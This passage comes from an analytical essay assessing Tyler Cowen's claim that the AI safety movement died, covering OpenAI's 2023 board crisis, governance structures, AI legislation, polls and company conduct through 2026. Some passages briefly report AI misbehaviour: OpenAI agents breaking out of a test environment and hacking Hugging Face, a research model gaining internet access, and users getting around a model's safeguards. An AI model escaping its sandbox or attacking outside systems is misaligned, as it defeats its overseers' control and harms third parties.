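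He doesn't mention Altman's firing in the column, though it would have been obvious evidence for his argument that the safety movement had failed. He also doesn't say whether the board structures had worked or whether effective altruists made bad directors. His history is imprecise too. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were writing about dangerous AI in the mid-2000s, but effective altruism got its name only around 2011.

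The two companies' structures differ more than the column suggests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes the trust that Anthropic added to this structure. Under the company's charter, the trust would eventually elect three of the five directors, and the first trustees were largely aligned with effective altruism. Cowen may have had that in mind when he discussed the movement and the structures together.

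Cowen's fullest comments on the movement come from a talk at the University of St Andrews in December 2022, which New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI [color him skeptical]* (2023) quotes at length. He said he was favourably inclined towards effective altruism but more sceptical than its members about "the extreme emphasis on existential risk", and he thought they looked at AI from the wrong level. He could see the case for stopping all progress if somebody had a magic wand, but he said nobody did. He also made the argument about China that he repeated in his March 2023 post.

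He also suspected that people who obsessed over alignment had so far made AI riskier by getting everyone to think about the terrible things it could do, and he doubted that alignment would work. Even if researchers succeeded with 97 per cent of systems, he said, the other 3 per cent could reproduce and take over. This is an odd argument for someone who wanted to go "full steam ahead", because the risk of catastrophe from a few failures is a reason to build fewer powerful systems. His doubt is also hard to reconcile with his November 2023 column, in which he expected engineers to manage alignment.

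Cowen did not discuss effective altruists as directors in these passages. He disagreed with their forecasts and their global point of view, but he did not write there that effective altruism wrecked OpenAI.

### Whether effective altruism was to blame

Others made that accusation outright. Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism and their misapplication of it could have set back the benefits of AI, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He mocked fancy job titles like the one Toner held at Georgetown and argued that founders lead the best companies. Khosla had money at stake, and in his opening argument he asserted that the directors' beliefs were connected to their decision without showing how.

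The news site Semafor made a more careful case, counting three directors with deep ties to the movement. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* answers that only Toner and McCauley had such ties. None of the long-standing effective altruists its author asked considered D'Angelo one of them. His name had never appeared on the movement's online forum, where Toner's had come up 87 times and McCauley's 24. Counting mentions is crude, but it supports the main point that Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman without D'Angelo and Sutskever. D'Angelo had also co-founded and run a company worth billions, so inexperience in business cannot explain his vote.

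Their ideas may still have mattered once the staff revolted. A director who believes it can be right to let the company collapse will hold out longer than one who doesn't. Jaan Tallinn, who invests in AI companies and has given millions to nonprofits linked to effective altruism, was harsher than some of the movement's critics. He said the crisis had exposed the fragility of voluntary governance schemes inspired by the movement, and that the world should not rely on them.

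### Whether another structure would have held

Thompson blamed the nonprofit form. He accepted that the directors had done their job but thought they had no leverage because OpenAI was not a for-profit company with enough capital to be independent. He called it a "myth" that anything but a for-profit corporation is the right way to organise a company. He admitted that he had long opposed AI "doomers" and was wary of a story that fit his views so well.

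His argument confuses the effects of nonprofit control with the effects of depending on Microsoft. OpenAI was weak because it needed Microsoft's money and computers, and a for-profit start-up with the same needs would have been weak too. Nonprofits can also control successful businesses. Felix Salmon of Axios, whom Aspan quotes, gave the examples of Patagonia and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, where a nonprofit spends the money that the business earns. In those cases, both the nonprofit and the business want the business to do well. OpenAI's nonprofit had to be ready to ruin its business, and that kind of control is much harder to enforce.

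*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* traces the weakness to the way OpenAI paid people. The title comes from a theory by Hart and Luigi Zingales about how public companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by polluting. A small shareholder may dislike pollution, but her few shares won't decide the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible and sells. Boards know this, so they start polluting before any bidder appears. OpenAI guarded against such shareholders but then gave its staff and main supplier a share of future profits. These "superstakeholders", as the Harvard chapter calls them, brought Altman back.

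OpenAI could hardly have avoided this. Levine observed that a lab hoping to be first to AGI must hire very talented and driven people, who will probably be more enthusiastic about AI than the mission allows. People who are nervous about AI would suit the mission better but probably wouldn't reach AGI first.

In *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, the economist Joshua Gans asked whether the plan could have worked even with a board in full control. In the model he used, safe AGI is possible and cheap, and a socially minded laboratory has funders who accept lower profits so long as it breaks even. The laboratory wants as little unrestricted AGI in the world as possible, and it races against a company that wants only profit.

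An example with invented numbers shows why the laboratory tends to lose. Suppose 80 customers will pay $10 for either version of AGI, while 20 will pay $10 for a safe version and $30 for an unrestricted one. The laboratory sells only the safe version and earns $1,000. If the company has the market to itself, it sells safe AGI to the 80 and unrestricted AGI to the 20, and earns $1,400. The company has more to gain from winning, so it invests more in the race.

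If the laboratory happens to win, it can keep the company out only if the company could not cover its costs by competing. Gans thinks the company would more likely enter, sell only the unrestricted version and cut the price. More than 20 people might then use the unrestricted version. The laboratory would have done better not to race, and Gans concludes that its existence makes no difference to what the world ends up with. If he is right, the fight over OpenAI's board hardly mattered for safety.

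The result depends on assuming that a laboratory affects the world only through the products it sells. But a careful leader might also publish safety methods that rivals adopt, or persuade governments to act. Gans acknowledged that OpenAI seemed to be winning at the time, contrary to the model's prediction, though nobody had yet built AGI. He preferred a global effort run by governments.

In The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley also argued that governments must regulate AI companies, because the companies cannot be relied on to govern themselves under the pressure of profit. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied for the new board that they did not accept the pair's account. They cited the WilmerHale review and wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". Their reply is evidence about Altman from two directors who owed their seats to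 the deal that restored him, but it has no bearing on whether a nonprofit board can overrule a company when the staff and investors want something else.

### The restructuring of 2025

The new board at first planned to give up control. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained the plan in *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), an April interview on the podcast Capitalisn't. The business would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would become an ordinary corporate foundation that gave money to health, education and science. She objected that OpenAI's legal purpose was to make sure AI benefited humanity, and that grants to other good causes were no substitute. One of the hosts added, and Chan Loui agreed, that the existing cap on returns barely constrained investors, and that nonprofit control would cost them money only when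 the most profitable course was bad for humanity, which was when control was meant to matter.

OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce a charity's purpose. The business still became a public benefit corporation in October, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove its directors. The foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent, and OpenAI removed the cap on investors' profits.

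The foundation therefore kept formal control, but the conditions that defeated the board in 2023 remain. Staff still own shares and can still work elsewhere, and OpenAI still needs other companies' money and computers. The foundation also has more to lose. Chan Loui had put the nonprofit's own funds at only about $30 million, whereas OpenAI valued the foundation's new stake at around $130 billion. Directors who provoked another revolt by dismissing a chief executive would put most of the foundation's wealth at risk.

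## The May 2024 column: did the AI safety movement die?

Cowen opened his May 2024 column by naming that month as the one in which "the AI safety movement died", but he ended it more cautiously, writing that the movement's influence "may have waned". On 23 May he linked to the column in a Marginal Revolution post, *The death of the AI safety movement?*, where he wrote that "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement. That is much easier to defend than the claim that the movement died, because a movement can be past its peak and still achieve a good deal.

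### Cowen's evidence

Cowen thought the movement had probably peaked in March 2023 with the pause letter, which he called a bad idea that "got nowhere". By May 2024, he thought, politicians and companies were both moving away from the movement's goals. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and his bipartisan working group on AI had just published guidance for federal policy. Cowen highlighted its support for research and its emphasis on keeping the American lead over China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released more capable models that spring, and he expected competition to bring more.

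The rest of his evidence is weaker. He repeated his argument from market prices, this time pointing to record highs in the stock market. He also wrote that top scientists were not publishing models in Science or Nature in which AI ends the world. That may be true of formal models, but Science had just published a letter about extreme risks from AI by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others. It urged governments to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments", as Semafor reported in the same briefing that summarised his column.

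Cowen also cited the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the pause letter and then published a model in which AI adds very little to world output. Cowen thought Acemoglu was too pessimistic about the gains but called the paper "hardly a foreboding of doom". But smaller gains justify less risk. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, then under Jones's formula an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year justifies a yearly extinction risk of up to 1 in 60, while one that raises it by 0.1 per cent justifies only up to 1 in 6,000. Acemoglu's paper is reassuring only if AI stays too weak to be dangerous, and Cowen did not expect it to stay weak.

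Cowen's last example was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had helped start the worry about existential risk and had now published a more optimistic book, *Deep Utopia*. The book is about how people would find meaning once technology had solved their problems. Bostrom mostly assumes in it that AI goes well, so it is poor evidence that he had stopped worrying.

### Safety work without a safety movement

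Cowen wrote that the work of "actually making artificial intelligence safer" had only now begun in earnest, and in the blog post he expected it to continue "under many guises, both private and governmental". He rejected holding AI back until someone had shown it to be safe. He thought nobody could show that in advance, any more than the first printers could have prevented dangerous books. In his view, companies should "forge ahead", offer their systems to users and correct problems as they appear.

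This works when the problems appear after release and are small enough to correct. Mowshowitz, criticising the same assumption in the Schumer report, warned that a model might one day be dangerous before its developer released it. OpenAI had such a case in 2026. Derek Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, describes how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, worked together to break out of a test environment and hack Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages, so people could study what had gone wrong. That supports Cowen's point about learning from failures, but serving more customers would not have revealed this failure safely.

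Cowen's main worry in the column was the hundreds of AI bills pending in state legislatures, which he called the biggest obstacle to AI development. His one example was a California bill that "would require pre-approval for advanced systems". This was almost certainly SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. Cowen overstated its requirements, because developers would have had to evaluate their own models, not get a regulator's approval. The example also fits badly with his claim that the AI safety movement had died, since SB 1047 was the movement's own bill and passed the California Senate in the week the column was circulating.

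### The part OpenAI plays in the argument

The OpenAI crisis plays no part in the column. The Irish Times and Financial Advisor both reprinted it in full, and Altman's firing appears in neither version. If the movement peaked in March 2023, as Cowen says, it had been declining for eight months when the board acted, so the board's defeat could at most have hastened the decline.

He did mention OpenAI in the blog post, saying he had drafted the column before "some of the recent controversies" there and that its argument did not depend on how one read them. He meant the events of May 2024, not the firing, though he did not specify which ones. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI smarter than humans, left in mid-May, as Mowshowitz's *AI #64* (2024) reported. Leike then publicly criticised the company's attitude to safety, and it emerged that OpenAI had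 made departing employees sign agreements not to disparage it. The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus* covers both disputes. The Schumer report came out just after the two resignations, so Cowen was probably thinking of what followed them.

Soon after Altman's return, the technology writer Max Read wrote in his newsletter, Read Max, that the November crisis probably marked the beginning of the end of an era in which Silicon Valley executives "happily dabbled in A.I. doomerism". He thought talk of extinction had been useful to them because it advertised the power of their products, attracted researchers who believed in the risk, drew attention away from more ordinary harms and supported regulation that would protect established companies. Then the board showed that some people meant it, and that their beliefs could cost investors money. Read predicted that Altman and his peers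 would talk less about extinction and release models more often.

Read's account explains more than Cowen's because it identifies a reason for executives to change their behaviour. Read mainly described how investors and managers used the fear of extinction, but he also suspected that the fear itself would fade from public attention.

### The replies

Mowshowitz first responded in *AI #65* (2024), where he wrote that the timing of such a claim had rarely been worse. Cowen told him he was not retracting any of it.

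Mowshowitz answers more fully in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* (2024); RTFB stands for "read the bill". He read the report line by line and agreed that it favoured innovation and competition with China. It proposed at least $32 billion a year for AI. But he also found in it nearly every policy that safety advocates considered important. The senators wanted a framework for deciding when developers must test models before release, and more money for the government's AI Safety Institute. They asked when the United States should restrict exports of powerful AI systems, and whether it should classify the most capable ones, as it does information about nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz did not remember considering that last idea before. He found it "hard not to consider this a win".

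Mowshowitz admitted that the senators had avoided the movement's language. The words "existential" and "catastrophic" each appear once in the report, in an appendix, and "extinction" does not appear. Most of the proposals only encourage other committees to consider something. He showed that Cowen had described only half of the report, but a list of suggestions was not much of a victory. Congress has still not passed a law on the most powerful models.

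Brian Chau, whose commentary on effective altruism Cowen had shared during the crisis, agreed with him about the politicians. Chau campaigned against SB 1047 and wrote in his newsletter, From the New World, that legislators of different parties and countries had become more optimistic within six months of the bill's introduction. He called this a rebuttal to the movement.

Another interpretation is that in those months the movement lost hope that companies would restrain themselves voluntarily, and turned to legislatures instead. The board structures and the pause letter, the two efforts Cowen described in his short history of the movement, both depended largely on such restraint. Jaan Tallinn gave up on that kind of arrangement after the crisis, and Toner and McCauley called for government regulation in the same month as Cowen's column. SB 1047 fits this account but not Cowen's, since a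 dying movement would be unlikely to produce the kind of bill he considered most likely to obstruct AI.

### The law since 2024

For about a year and a half, political events mostly favoured Cowen's view. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed SB 1047, while xAI and eventually Anthropic supported it, according to Astral Codex Ten. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in early 2026 that opportunity, not risk, was now driving many political decisions. He said worry about AI risk had peaked in 2023–2024, and blamed some of its "least sensible voices" for the backlash.

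California enacted SB 53 in 2025 and New York enacted the RAISE Act at the end of that year, but both laws are weak. They apply to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to Lawfare. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a 2026 Substack post, lists what SB 53 leaves out, including outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Companies must describe their approach to safety but need not show that it works, and fines are capped at $1 million per violation. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group that had lobbied against SB 1047, concluded that SB 53 imposed no "meaningful safety duty". Cowen had feared that the states would significantly restrict AI development, but these laws do not.

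He also expected the many state bills to lead to a single, fairly light federal system. That has not happened. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most powerful models as of 4 December 2026, but none had become law. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, a requirement Cowen had wrongly attributed to the California bill.

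The record of enacted law still supports Cowen's view. His broader judgement, that the federal government was more interested in accelerating AI than in hindering it, held until 2026 but has since become doubtful. One of his own columns contains some of the best evidence against it.

### Public opinion

A movement's influence depends partly on public opinion, though Cowen cited no polls in the column. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities in both parties, while only 8 per cent said AI was developing too slowly.

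This counts against Cowen, though the question did not ask people why they were worried, and people can want AI to slow down without sharing the movement's view of extinction risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026. It argues that the movement was still active enough to protest but needed a broader base.

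The poll also followed an unusual month for AI safety. On 9 September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and wrote that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) reproduces the post, which shows 170 million views, and writes that AI safety "hit the big time" that week. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Dozens of politicians called for new rules, according to Derek Thompson.

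### What the companies did

In spring 2024 AI companies were releasing models as fast as they could, and Cowen was right to treat this as a defeat for people who wanted a pause. By autumn 2026 the companies' behaviour had become the strongest evidence against his claim that the AI safety movement was dead.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, so that work on the risks could keep up. According to *Hey Dario* (2026), a hostile Washington Free Beacon editorial, leaders at OpenAI, xAI and Google joined him. Read had predicted that executives would talk this way less often.

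In August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause of some training. OpenAI (November 2026) wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that in late September the company shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short in alignment tests. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that will assess its safety work from within the company and publish their findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

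Cowen could fairly answer that some of this is the case-by-case correction he recommended. OpenAI found a problem, stopped, changed its procedures and carried on. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Still, "forge ahead" poorly describes a company that halted its most advanced training and withheld a new model.

Critics also question the motives behind calls to slow down. Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the wish may be sincere but points out that extra time would help the leading laboratories strategically. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of his company to bank supervision, but Karpf replies that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties. He concludes that nobody can rely on the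 industry to restrain itself. Others had drawn the same lesson from OpenAI's board in 2023, and nothing in the new arrangements refutes it.

The companies still have not accepted the pause letter's demand. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit to keep AI systems from taking over the whole process of improving AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). But he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees and wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. Cowen was right that the proposal from those in the movement who wanted to stop would get nowhere, but those who wanted to slow down have won over some of the people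 who run the companies.

### The pace of development

Cowen was right about the speed of progress. Whatever else the AI safety movement had achieved by late 2026, it had not slowed AI down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In November 2026, it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-related tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

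But the speed of AI progress also explains much of the movement's recovery. Cowen treated better models as a sign that the argument was over, but two years later they were one of the main reasons people reopened it. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing "drastically" faster since about the summer.

### What Cowen has said since

Cowen's more recent work focuses more on governments than on the movement. When he interviewed Altman for *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, October 2025), he compared AI with nuclear power, which he said depends on government insurance because people are "Nervous Nellies" even when the plants are safe. He worried that the government would become the AI companies' "insurer of first resort", while Altman expected it to be only the insurer of last resort.

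Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026) quotes the end of a March 2026 column in which Cowen went further, writing that the biggest risk came not from AI companies but from the possibility that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". He included the United States, and gave the Vietnam War as an example of what it might do without constraint. In 2023 he had mainly worried about China getting the most powerful AI first. He still wanted America to win the race, but now thought winning could be dangerous too.

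In June the federal government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 after officials concluded that users had got around some of its safeguards. Anthropic had to withhold the model from non-US citizens, and the only practical way to comply was to withdraw it altogether. Cowen, who disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, wrote in The Free Press that the government had "finally declared an AI model too dangerous for unrestricted use", and that this could cripple AI progress in America and abroad. Anthropic disputed that anyone had broken the safeguards, and Cowen thought the danger was debatable. Even so, he had expected Washington to favour acceleration in May 2024, and it had now done more to restrict a leading model than any state had.

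In August, when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, Cowen answered, "Not much." He said that politics and the economy would affect the exact speed and that a major AI company might go bankrupt, but he expected the technology to keep growing, as the internet did after the dot-com crash. He also signed a 2026 statement with hundreds of economists, researchers and technology figures. The Cato Institute summarises it as a warning that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, bringing great wealth and large-scale job losses.

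By September Cowen was again asking people worried about AI risk to name investments that followed from their beliefs. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) replied that they had been doing so for years and had mostly advised buying. He had profited from one of their tips, the chipmaker Nvidia. He explained that people who fear AI expect it to become extremely powerful, which is a reason to own shares until the catastrophe arrives.
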